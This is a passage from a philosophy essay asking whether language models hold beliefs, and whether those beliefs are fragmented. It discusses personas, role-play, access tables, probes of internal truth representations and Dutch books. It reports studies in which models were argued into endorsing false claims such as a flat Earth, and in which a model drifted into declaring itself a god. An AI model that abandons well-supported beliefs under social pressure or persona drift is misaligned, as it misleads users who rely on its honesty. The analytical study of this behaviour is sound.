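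The instance-persona view makes each believer more coherent, but human cases count against it. After an iron rod passed through his head, the railway worker Phineas Gage changed so much in character that his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we still think he was the same person. The view also implies that Aura is a new mind that starts with someone else's memories, because Aura has access to everything the assistant learned earlier in the conversation.

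The model-persona view has the opposite problem, since two conversations with Aura share no memories. One user might convince Aura that a news story is true while another convinces it that the story is false. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a mind with many branches could believe different things in different branches because it has had different experiences in each, much as a person believes different things at different times. This is close to saying that Aura is one believer with an access table whose choice conditions are conversations.

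Neither view divides the kidney model into two believers. Both prompts presumably elicit the same helpful assistant, unless betting language is enough to elicit a different character. Personas may explain why a model's values change over a long conversation, but they probably don't explain a gap between its estimates and its bets.

### A physician and an astrologer

A model that plays two roles is a more obvious case for several believers. Suppose a user tells a model that her birthday is 3 March and that she has had headaches since she started taking a new blood-pressure tablet. She asks it to answer first as a physician and then as an astrologer. It attributes the headaches to the tablet in the first answer and to Saturn in the second. To decide whether one divided agent gave both answers, we could ask whether the two roles share information, whether what one learns reaches the other, and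 whether they have the same goals.

| | Both roles in one conversation | Each role in its own conversation | Dr Ames and Dr Bose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they share background knowledge? | Yes | Yes | Much of it |
| Does what the user tells one reach the other? | Yes | No | Only if they talk or share notes |
| Do they have the same goals? | Probably | Probably | Many, but each has her own as well |

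Shared information is weak evidence of a single believer, because two doctors may have attended the same medical school and read the same file. Learning that spreads from one role to another is better evidence. For example, a user might correct her birthday to 3 May while talking to the physician, and the astrologer, who has more use for the date, might then draw up her chart for that day. We shouldn't require everything to spread, since Egan expects a divided believer's fragments to respond to different evidence. Two people in the same room would also pass this test, because both would hear the correction.

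A stricter test would use information that isn't in the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small test of this kind on Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation where the model had come to talk like Aura. They kept the text the same but shifted the stored internal activity from the model's earlier turns towards the assistant. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one always called itself a "language model". The model's later replies therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as on the words in the transcript. Two people who take turns adding to a document have no such connection. The result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it is a reason to treat roles in the same conversation as parts of one agent.

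We can test whether the two roles share goals by having the user ask the astrologer whether she should stop taking her tablets until Saturn moves on. If the model steps out of character and tells her to speak to a doctor first, the same concern for her health governs both roles. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not.

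One agent can give two sets of answers without having two sets of beliefs. When Lewis put his beliefs about Princeton together, he saw a mistake and corrected it. If the user asks the model to drop both roles and say whether Saturn causes headaches, and it says no whichever role came last, then the astrologer's answers were a performance. Research on what happens inside the network is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin report that Sturgeon and colleagues found that convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found that a representation of whether a claim is true depended on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that most roles are shallow and personas go deeper.

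On these criteria, the physician and the astrologer are probably one believer that is pretending in at least one of the two roles. The kidney model is a better candidate for a divided believer, because a single instance can give both answers with the same information and, as far as we know, the same goals, and nobody asked it to play a part.

### Are the answers too unstable for belief?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as using various means to pursue one goal. This is a problem for interpretationists, and also for those who think that beliefs are internal representations with the right causal role, because those representations also need to guide behaviour consistently from one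 prompt to the next.

They suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a different agent, so that a model that writes poetry on one day and plays chess on the next is two agents, each fairly stable. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply might explain why a model agrees with users who hold opposite opinions, but it doesn't explain the kidney case, where neither 30% nor 10% would obviously please the user.

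Coding agents are some of the best evidence on the other side. They divide a large task into steps, write a plan, test their work and try something else when a step fails. This behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the goals come from the user and that current agents typically start each session with no memory of the last. The two conclude that the evidence is suggestive but not decisive.

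*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) offers a different way to deny that the model is a believer. It treats the assistant as a fictional character that the model generates. The character's beliefs would help us predict the text, as a detective's beliefs help us follow a novel, but they would not be states of the model. The physician and the astrologer would then disagree only as two characters in a story do.

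Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for instability where we would least expect it. By a core belief they mean one that many other beliefs depend on, so that a believer protects it even when she can't answer an argument against it. They chose five false claims that contradict such beliefs or other well-established ones:

- The Earth is flat.
- The Apollo landing was fake.
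- Barcelona is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is false.
- 2 + 2 = 5.

They tried to talk 16 models into each claim, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on data can't really know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions, and criticised its way of arguing, but offered no evidence for the claims. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. Admitting some uncertainty didn't count as failure.

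All 16 models gave way at some point. Appeals to friendship were enough for the older ones, typically within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, then described how ships would look as they sailed away. Some newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted those appeals but gave way after longer arguments about the limits of their knowledge. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then accepted that they therefore couldn't reject the false claim.

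These results show that each model can fail, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any of them. If the runs were independent, a model that gave way in one conversation out of four would have a 76% chance of failing at least once in five. They also don't report how many failures were endorsements rather than suspensions of judgement, which matter less. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether a conversation ended when the model gave way or continued for all 20 turns.

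Sokol and colleagues claim only that the models didn't protect these beliefs as core beliefs should be protected, not that models have no beliefs. The models' firm initial rejection of the false claims also matters to an interpretationist, because it is a stable disposition across new conversations. It would help to know what a model does after it gives in to the user. If it agrees that the Earth is flat but still plans a flight from Santiago to Sydney across the far south, it is still treating the Earth as round in part of its behaviour. We might then call its belief fragmented, or suspect that it was only going along with the user.

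### People are unstable too

Smolin and Wilder point out that people show the same kinds of inconsistency as language models. We are bad at turning vague beliefs into precise numbers, the way someone asks a question affects our answers, and the probabilities we give often break the probability axioms. If such inconsistency ruled out belief, people would have no beliefs either. Even the core-belief results have a human parallel. A philosophy student who can't answer a sceptical argument may suspend judgement about arithmetic for the rest of the seminar, then rely on it to count her change at lunch.

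The comparison depends on how closely people and models match, though, and nobody has put people through the same conversations. Sokol and colleagues predict that people would more often admit they couldn't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway. None of the models did this at the point where it gave way. The comparison is also less useful for weak models, whose bets and estimates were only loosely related in Smolin and Wilder's main experiment.

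Human inconsistency is not a reason to treat separate conversations with a model as one believer. Someone who gives an event a 30% probability on Monday and bets on Tuesday as though it were 10% can remember Monday's answer, notice the conflict and resolve it. A model can't do that across two conversations unless a person or a program copies information from one into the other.

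## Does positing fragments explain a model's behaviour or only redescribe it?

Suppose someone asks why the invented kidney model turns down a bet that is good by its own estimate, and we answer that its betting fragment was active. If our only evidence for that fragment is that the model turned down the bet, we have only redescribed the behaviour. Norby thinks fragment explanations generally have this fault.

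Norby states the theory of fragmentation as a law. If you believe a claim, then whenever the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to reason and act as if the claim is true. According to Norby, the theory's only account of an active fragment is that it guides behaviour, and a belief guides your behaviour when you are disposed to act as if it is true. Under that definition, the law reduces to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

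We could give the law some content by finding out what makes particular beliefs active. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may recall it immediately when she sees the letters "Sal". Psychologists know a good deal about such effects, including how much they depend on when she last recalled the name and how often she has rehearsed it. But Norby argues that these generalisations predict her behaviour by themselves, and that the word "fragment" adds nothing.

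A defender could retreat to the weaker claim that someone who believes something will act as if it is true in at least some circumstances. But this is also true of other states of mind, such as what philosophers call acceptance, which a theory of belief ought to distinguish from belief. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may know that the tooth isn't gold but act as if it is for a few minutes to keep the conversation moving. The traditional view can distinguish the two, because on that view a believer acts on her belief across a wide range of circumstances, but it has no good account of Lewis's beliefs about Princeton.

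Norby also doubts that fragments match any real division in the mind. Memories about animals and memories about tools seem to depend on different brain systems, but fragments would have to be smaller than these systems. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding her of anything about spiders. Suppose she believes that octopuses have eight legs and aren't arachnids, and also that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. The theory would have to assign these inconsistent beliefs to different fragments, even though a single system stores them all.

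### One row per prompt

The objection is more pressing for language models than for people, because an experimenter can invent as many prompts as she likes. Suppose she writes an access table with one row per prompt and fills in whatever credence fits the model's answer. The table will reproduce every answer she has collected. It would do equally well for a program that picked a random number for each prompt and returned it every time, so its success isn't evidence that the model has beliefs, let alone fragmented ones. The table also doesn't predict what the model will do when she rewords the question.

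Elga and Rayo require each row to be coherent. Any single answer fits some coherent row, so the requirement rules something out only when one row covers several related answers.

Norby's point about acceptance also applies here. For the model that played an astrologer, one row would give a high credence to the claim that Saturn causes headaches, and that row would look just like one for something the model believes. To tell whether the astrologer was a performance, we had to check the model's answers when it dropped the role, and those are in other rows.

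### How finely to divide the conditions

Elga and Rayo cite Norby and concede that a table with very narrow conditions may become "a mere listing of overly specific dispositions". They propose that the conditions should strike a balance between two requirements:

- They should be fine enough to account for as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible.
- They should be coarse enough for the table to describe those dispositions in a reasonably systematic way.

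Jack's table meets the second requirement because its conditions are types of question. The condition "given a name and asked for an apartment number" could apply to any of his neighbours, not just Beatrice Ogden.

This also suggests an answer to the charge of triviality. We can tell whether somebody has offered the model a bet without knowing how it responds, so the condition doesn't presuppose the behaviour. Knowing that the model has been offered a bet also doesn't tell us whether it will accept, which answers Norby's possible reply that the condition alone explains the behaviour. If we add that the model's credence that the patient is ill is 0.10 in such cases, we can predict its response to bets at any odds, and also that it will refuse to pay 15 points for insurance that pays out 100 if the patient is ill. A single credence replaces a long list of responses, which is roughly what Elga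 and Rayo mean when they say that access tables explain behaviour by showing that it fits a pattern.

The octopus example isn't a problem for them, because they leave open what mechanism lies behind a row. Leaving this open also lets us attribute the same information to creatures with very different minds. Their example is a bar full of alien species, but a doctor and a language model would do as well. Norby allows that this may be the most charitable way to understand fragments, but he still thinks it trivial. So the defence depends on whether a table with few rows is useful.

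Elga and Rayo mention two attitudes toward the number of rows. A realist holds that exactly one table correctly represents the agent and looks for principles of interpretation that pick it out. Someone who treats tables as models judges each by how fruitful it is and makes no claim about which one the agent "really" has. For language models, one kind of fruitfulness is fairly easy to measure: how well a table predicts answers the theorist hasn't seen.

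### A contest on unseen prompts

To run such a test, an experimenter would collect a model's answers to some prompts and describe them in three ways: with one shared belief, with a few rows, and with one row per prompt. She would then use each description to predict the answers to new prompts.

The two models below are invented. Each answered ten prompts about the 70-year-old patient, and the table gives the probability of kidney disease (in per cent) that each answer implies.

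| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests for an estimate | 26, 31, 33 | 17, 22, 27 |
| Old bets | 7, 10, 13 | 14, 17, 23 |
| New requests for an estimate | 29, 32 | 16, 23 |
| New bets | 11, 9 | 24, 19 |

The experimenter fits each description to the old prompts. The shared belief is the average of all six old answers, which is 20% for both models. The two-row table averages estimates and bets separately, which gives 30% and 10% for the first model and 22% and 18% for the second. The table with one row per prompt has no row for a new prompt, so we add a rule that it copies the answer to the old prompt with the most similar wording. We stipulate that the first new estimate prompt is most similar to the third old one and the second to the first, while the first new bet prompt is most similar to the first old one and the second to the third.

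| Average error in percentage points | First model, old prompts | First model, new prompts | Second model, old prompts | Second model, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared belief | 10.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Two rows | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| One row per prompt | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.8 |

One row per prompt fits the old answers perfectly for both models but doesn't give the best predictions for either. For the first model, two rows give by far the best predictions. For the second, two rows fit the old answers slightly better than one row does but predict the new ones slightly worse, because the difference between 22% and 18% was only noise.

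We can work out how large a difference has to be before a second row helps. Suppose that answers to different wordings of the same type of prompt scatter around their average with a standard deviation of *s*. The experimenter has seen *n* prompts of each type, and the true gap between the types is *g*. On a new prompt, the average squared error is

one shared belief: s² + s²/(2n) + g²/4

two rows: s² + s²/n

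so two rows predict better when

g > s × √(2/n)

With a scatter of 5 points and three prompts of each type, the gap between the types has to exceed about 4 points to justify another row in the access table. With 50 prompts of each type, just over 1 point is enough. So with enough data, almost any real difference justifies another row. It may still be too small to call a fragment, and someone who treats access tables as models could reasonably leave a one-point difference out.

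For a fair comparison, we might also allow the single belief a constant shift, so that bets are always lower than estimates by the same factor. With one patient, this is equivalent to having two rows. With many patients, the shift adds only one number, whereas a second row adds one for every patient. We should therefore prefer two rows only if the gap between estimates and bets differs from patient to patient in a way that repeats. The closest test so far is Smolin and Wilder's attempt to add a second latent number, which hardly improved their predictions. The reversal curse better supports using separate rows, because we can identify the direction of a question in advance and expect the same failure for untested names.

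A harder version of the contest would use a new type of prompt, such as one that asks how much to pay for insurance against the disease. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether to group this prompt with estimates or with bets. If she waits until she has seen the answer, Norby is right that her table only redescribes the model's behaviour. The best predictions might instead come from copying the model's answer to the most similarly worded prompt. The model's answers would then depend on details of phrasing that neither one belief nor a table with a few rows can capture.

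### Fragments as parts of memory

Some philosophers think fragments should be more than useful descriptions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose that the mind stores beliefs in separate data structures and can search each one independently. Each structure stays internally consistent but may contradict the others, and several may hold copies of the same belief. New information normally changes only the structure active at the time.

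Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say what makes a fragment active, which Norby said the theory couldn't do without making fragments redundant. On their account, we open a new fragment when we enter a new environment and reactivate it when we return. For example, someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café will remember it faster if something reminds her of the café. If two fragments that contradict each other become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief is deleted or set aside. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call these principles speculative, but they can turn out to be false, unlike Norby's law.

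Fragmentation theories compete with the "web of belief", a single store in which every change leads to adjustments everywhere else. Experiments on conditioning are some of their best evidence against it. A dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings. If the bell then rings repeatedly without food in a second room, the dog stops salivating at it. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again, and people show the same effect. If the training in the second room had changed the dog's only record of the link between bell and food, the old response shouldn't return without new learning.

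In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave people 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth said that it hadn't. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials when answering questions such as why the fire was so intense. Over 90% of those corrected straight away could also recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both messages and that the type of question determined which one they used. But a single store of beliefs could produce this result if people found the explanation of the fire easier to retrieve than the correction.

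A third experiment gives them less support. Vul and Pashler asked people what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked again immediately or three weeks later. The average of someone's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess, especially after the three-week delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess could only have added error. That would follow if the first guess contained no noise, but if both guesses are noisy reports of one belief, averaging them cancels some of the noise. For example, if the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard deviation of about 7.

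Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite research on knowledge partitioning, which Lewandowsky and Kirsner describe as the context-dependent use of expertise. This is perhaps the closest human parallel to a model that uses a fact about a patient for an estimate but not for a bet. But similar behaviour doesn't establish similar storage, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. They see no important difference between having two databases but being able to use only one at a time, and having one database but being able to reach only half of it. They also say they have "absolutely no idea" how to find out whether limited access comes from a poor search or poor organisation.

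Researchers could adapt the conditioning experiment to a language model. They would train the model on a false claim in one kind of text, such as news reports, and then train it on questions and answers that correct the claim. If the model then answered questions correctly but still repeated the falsehood when writing a news report, the correction would have changed only part of what it had learned. That result would also give us a reason, independent of the kidney case, to use the kind of text as a choice condition.

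### One belief state with limited processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* gives a processing explanation that doesn't require divided beliefs. The explanation starts by defining access in terms of behaviour. A system has access to some information for producing a given behaviour in a given condition if it is disposed, in that condition, to make the behaviour depend on the information.

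With its third component, Stalnaker's machine gives the same report for two even numbers as for two odd ones, since both sums are even. One component registers whether the first number is even, but the machine's behaviour never depends on that fact alone. A fragment has to guide behaviour in at least some conditions, so the machine has limited access to information without having fragmented beliefs. Its design explains the limit.

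The article makes a similar argument about Lewis. If a coherent fragment includes the beliefs that Nassau Street runs east-west and that the railway is parallel to it, it must also include the belief that the railway doesn't run north-south. But Lewis may never have been disposed to say so, and if he had wanted to see more of the track, he might have set off north or south along it. In that case he simply hadn't drawn the inference. Egan attributes different dispositions to Lewis, which fit the fragments much better. Lewis's own brief account doesn't settle which dispositions he had.

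The alternative still has to specify the conditions under which information is accessible. To explain how a logician can understand two formulas without seeing that one entails the other, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* says that she can access what she knows about them when asked what they mean, but not when asked about the entailment. This account keeps the left-hand column of an access table, which lists the conditions, but no longer requires each row to be coherent. That seems an improvement for a language model that contradicts itself within one reply.

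It is less clear that limited processing explains the kidney case, since the model would have to struggle to compare a probability of 30% with a break-even point of 20%. We could check by telling the model the break-even point. If it then accepts the bet, it had probably been miscalculating. If it still refuses but continues to estimate the probability at 30% when asked, difficulty with arithmetic isn't the reason. Letting the model reason for longer is a less useful check, because reasoning might help it calculate or might bring two fragments together, as happened when Lewis compared his beliefs.

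The article doesn't describe how any actual mind processes information, and notes that doing so would take empirical work. Studying people this way is slow and indirect, but when a language model's weights are public, researchers can record and alter the network's activity at every step.

### What would count as a belief inside a model?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network partly because the usual ways of getting people to reveal their credences don't work on a model. For example, we can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and might not be motivated by it.

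Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small separate program that receives the network's internal activity as it processes a sentence and tries to work out whether the network treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. The probe's readings should mostly be correct for claims that the model ought to know, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
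- Coherence. The readings should roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, and they shouldn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They should also extend to compound sentences built with "and" or "not".
- Uniformity. The same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- Use. The model should rely on the representation in deciding what to write. If experimenters alter it so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, the model should start giving worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

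No single criterion is enough. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on sets of true and false sentences, none of which contained a negation. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence has a similar weakness, because "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" under negation.

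Uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across domains, conflicts with some kinds of fragmentation. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They see weak evidence of this in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the pattern of activity separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences. If a model encoded its credences differently when estimating and when betting, a probe trained on estimates would fail on bets.

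But a model could satisfy uniformity and still be fragmented in Elga and Rayo's sense. Suppose one pattern of activity represents the probability of disease under every prompt, and it registers 30% when someone asks for an estimate and 10% when someone offers a bet. The model satisfies uniformity because we read the probability the same way in both cases. But it would do badly on coherence, at least if the two prompts count as ways of asking about the same claim. Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly so that we can understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way, which a defender of fragments denies.

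They also allow that better methods could make a complicated system look uniform. If we had a theory of where in the network to look for each belief, one general procedure might find them all. A procedure that took the type of prompt into account could be like an access table for the inside of the network. But it would have the same problem with fineness of grain, because a researcher who used a separate probe for every prompt could find a belief almost anywhere.

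### Reading out what Anna believes

One recent experiment shows how a question can select between two answers inside a network. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could complete sentences about both what Anna thinks and the facts. The experimenters then looked for the network activity responsible for each kind of completion.

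Researchers found one small slice of activity that carried the colour. When they copied it from a text about a red cup into a text about a blue one, the answer changed from blue to red. The slice wasn't specific to belief. A slice found using questions about Anna's belief also changed the answers to questions about reality, with 87 to 95% of the effect across three model families.

A different slice of activity, at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported the cup's real colour or the colour Anna believed it to be. Steele and colleagues took this slice from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. In every case, the model answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour of the other object, so the inserted activity changed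 which colour the model reported without supplying the colour itself. When they removed this slice from one model during an otherwise normal run, its accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random slice of the same size had almost no effect.

These results come from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a small set of sentence patterns. They also concern beliefs that a text attributes to a character. A model can output "Anna thinks the cup is blue" without having any credence about cups, just as a novelist can keep track of what her characters know. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether anything they found meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

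Still, their method could be adapted to the kidney case. An experimenter could take activity from a bet about a different patient, whose risk the model puts at 60%, and insert part of it into a request for an estimate about the 70-year-old. If the estimate fell from 30% to 10%, the inserted activity would have switched the model to its betting credence for the 70-year-old. If the estimate moved towards 60%, the activity would have carried over the other patient's number. The first result would be good evidence for something like an access table inside the network, and it wouldn't require two separate stores.

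### Does a model's internal sense of truth last through a conversation?

Finding a stable representation of truth with a probe might help with Norby's problem about acceptance. A model that outputs the claim that Saturn causes headaches while internally representing it as false would merely be going along with the user. But Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such representations can change, as they report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

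Working mainly with a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they trained a probe on yes-or-no questions with settled answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they gave the model both the true and the false answer and recorded its activity as it processed each one. Their measure of how well the model separates the two is

margin = Σ (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

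where the sum covers all the questions and a higher score means that the probe reads the answer as more factual. A negative margin means that false answers register as more factual than true ones.

They first told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a couple of reversed answers as examples. The probe's margin became negative. The probe may have been detecting which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, so they trained a new one on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day instruction. This forced it to find a pattern that meant the same thing in both settings.

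The new probe still reversed during some conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions related to the conversation but about the same as before for general facts. Replaying a script the model hadn't written had much the same effect, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one.

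A defender of fragments could say that the conversation had activated a different row, with different credences about the model's own nature but the same credences about sound and vacuums. An ordinary change of mind would also leave credences about general facts unchanged, but another experiment makes a lasting change of mind less likely. When the text was an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representation swung back and forth as the speakers took turns. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing whatever role fits the conversation. Each role could have its own row, but an actor reading both parts in a play would also switch with each line, and we wouldn't say she believed either part.

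The probe may also have stopped measuring what it measured at the start. A negative margin could mean that the model now represents a false claim as true, or that the same pattern of activity now represents something else, such as what this character would say. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the model's activity along one of these patterns could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, which is a reason to suspect the second. We could distinguish the two by testing whether the change spreads to behaviour outside the script. If the model had come to represent chakras as a real cause of illness, it should give them some weight when a user later in the same conversation asks it to choose between two treatments for her brother's kidney disease.

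## Is a fragmented model irrational or dishonest?

Suppose a trader knows that the invented kidney model's credence in disease is 0.30 when someone asks for a probability and 0.10 when someone offers a bet. She trades tickets that pay $1 if the 70-year-old patient is ill. In one conversation, she asks for the probability and then sells the model a ticket for $0.30. In another, she offers the model a bet and buys a ticket from it for $0.10.

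| | If the patient is ill | If he is well |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket the model bought for $0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Ticket the model sold for $0.10 | −$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The model loses 20 cents whether or not the patient is ill, although each trade was fair by the credence that guided it. If the trader charged $0.29 and paid $0.11 instead, each trade would have an expected gain of one cent by the credence that guided it, but the model would still lose 18 cents overall.

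This is a Dutch book, like the pair of rain tickets, but the buyer's credences there broke the negation rule. Here each row obeys the probability axioms, so the fault comes from combining them. No single credence makes both trades acceptable, because the ticket would have to be worth at least $0.30 and at most $0.10.

It doesn't follow that either trade was irrational. Elga and Rayo quote Stalnaker's view that all of a person's actions may be rational, in that each is guided by a coherent view of the world towards something she wants, even if no single view guides them all. The fragmented choice rule applies this standard to actions one row at a time. A defender of fragments can therefore say that the model made two reasonable trades but has an unreasonable set of dispositions.

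Even that criticism assumes a single agent. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers may simply disagree, like a husband and wife whose trades lose 20 cents from their joint account. A company that gave the model money to trade with would lose the same amount whether there was one believer or two.

The loss also depends on the trader knowing which prompt to use for each trade. A careless trader might sell to the model at $0.10 under the betting prompt and buy from it at $0.30 after asking for an estimate, and the model would then gain 20 cents for certain. Most users aren't trading against the model, and how much the division harms them depends on which number is the better guide.

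### When unity makes things worse

Suppose that 30% of patients like this one are ill, and that the model uses each row for half of its decisions. We can measure its inaccuracy by the squared difference between its credence and the truth (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not), averaged over many such patients.

| Credence for estimates | Credence for bets | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
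| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If the model adopted 0.10 for every purpose, the trader could no longer exploit it, but it would become less accurate. Egan similarly argues that if the evidence strongly supports a claim, it is better for a person to believe it in one fragment and suspend judgement in another than to reject it everywhere.

Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that being unable to keep everything in mind at once is not people's only excuse for being fragmented. Some of our ways of forming beliefs, including perception, may work in a way that would make fragmentation better than unity even with unlimited processing power. Mechanisms that produce beliefs immediately are dangerous when they are sometimes wrong. A person stuck with such a mechanism can benefit from quarantining the beliefs it produces. Errors then don't spread through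 her other beliefs by inference, and they misdirect less of what she does.

Suppose that whenever someone hears a rustle in the grass, she is instantly certain that a predator is there, and she is right one time in ten. Stepping back lowers her welfare by 1 unit but prevents a loss of 100 if she is right. Moving the whole camp lowers it by 50 and prevents a further loss of 100 if she is right. On average, stepping back gains her 9 units and moving the camp loses her 40. If her certainty guides both decisions, she loses an average of 31 units per rustle, but if it only makes her step back, she gains 9.

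A single credence of 0.10 would also lead her to step back and leave the camp where it is, so fragments do no better here than one accurate credence. Egan's argument is about agents who can't have that credence, because their senses make them certain. He adds a different kind of case, in which a philosophy class convinces someone that there is no causation. She can't play billiards with that in mind. It may be rational for her to let the conviction guide what she says in the seminar while her ordinary beliefs guide her shots.

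Language models also form some beliefs quickly and unreliably, if they have beliefs at all. Some of the models that Sokol and colleagues tested accepted that the Earth is flat after a few friendly messages. Because the weights didn't change, the error stayed in that conversation. A model that carried every user's claims into its other conversations would be more unified and much easier to corrupt. This is a reason to keep conversations separate, but it doesn't justify the kidney model's two credences, because nothing in that case suggests that either credence came from an unreliable source that the other needed protection from.

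### How much unity is enough?

Elga and Rayo agree that a rational person need not be completely unified, since that would require logical omniscience. But they think rationality often requires her to think in ways that make her more unified, as Watson did when he worked through Moriarty's sentence instead of betting on impulse. They treat thinking as a choice like any other, worth making when its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

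Suppose someone offers the kidney model a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1. At a credence of 0.10, the model expects to lose half a point by accepting, so it would decline. But suppose the betting row also gives a one-in-four chance that further thought would raise the credence to 0.30, at which the model would expect to gain half a point by accepting. Thinking first is then worth 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125 points, and the model should do it if thinking loses it fewer points than that. If the payoffs were a hundred times smaller, the model might reasonably decline without thinking further.

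The calculation uses the betting row's probabilities for what further thought would reveal. If the probability of a change of mind is zero in that row, thinking has no expected benefit, and the model will keep turning down a bet that is favorable according to its other row. Applying the choice rule one row at a time can therefore preserve a division that anyone looking at the whole table would want to repair.

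Egan doubts that we yet have good principles for comparing fragmented states. It seems better for well-supported information to be available for more purposes, but we can't measure this by counting the fragments that include it. It also matters which purposes. A driver in Baltimore needs access to her beliefs about Baltimore's streets but not to those about New Brunswick's. The kidney model does badly by this standard, because the patient's risk is just as relevant to a bet as to an estimate.

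Some ways of resolving conflicts between beliefs are better than others. Egan thinks that someone who notices a conflict does fairly well if she compares the evidence for the two beliefs and gives up the one with less support. A language model can do this only when both conflicting answers are in its context window.

### An author who expects mistakes

Some philosophers think that beliefs can be inconsistent even when each one is rational. Their standard example is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. Anna has written a history book and has good reason to believe each claim in it. She also knows that people make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. If she believes that too, her beliefs can't all be true.

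In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) argues that the example doesn't show a conflict between rationality and consistency. According to Lai, the usual demand for consistency assumes that a person's beliefs form a single system that is always active. If Anna's beliefs are fragmented, that assumption is false and the demand doesn't apply to her. If they are unified, she has every claim and all her evidence in mind at once, so she isn't justified in believing what she wrote in the preface. Lai compares her in that case to someone who has written a book of only two sentences and vividly recalls the justification for both.

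The first half of this argument is too permissive, because it would protect any divided believer, including the kidney model, from a charge of inconsistency simply because it was divided. And the fact that a norm does not apply to Anna does not make her beliefs consistent, as Lai concludes.

The second half assumes that perfect recall removes any reason to expect an error. Suppose the book makes 300 claims and Anna, with all her evidence in mind, has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so her credence that the book contains a mistake should be about 0.95. In reply to a related objection, Lai argues that if we had to take account of every remote possibility of error, we couldn't rationally believe that there is still furniture in a room we have just left. But we can believe something with a credence of 0.99,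 which leaves room for error. One coherent credence function can therefore represent Anna's attitudes without fragments, whereas none can give the same patient both a 30% and a 10% chance of being ill.

### Do these norms apply to language models?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models are subject to norms of coherence and that others are arational, which means that the norms of rationality don't apply to them. They call a toaster arational for the same reason. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms apply to her and she breaks them.

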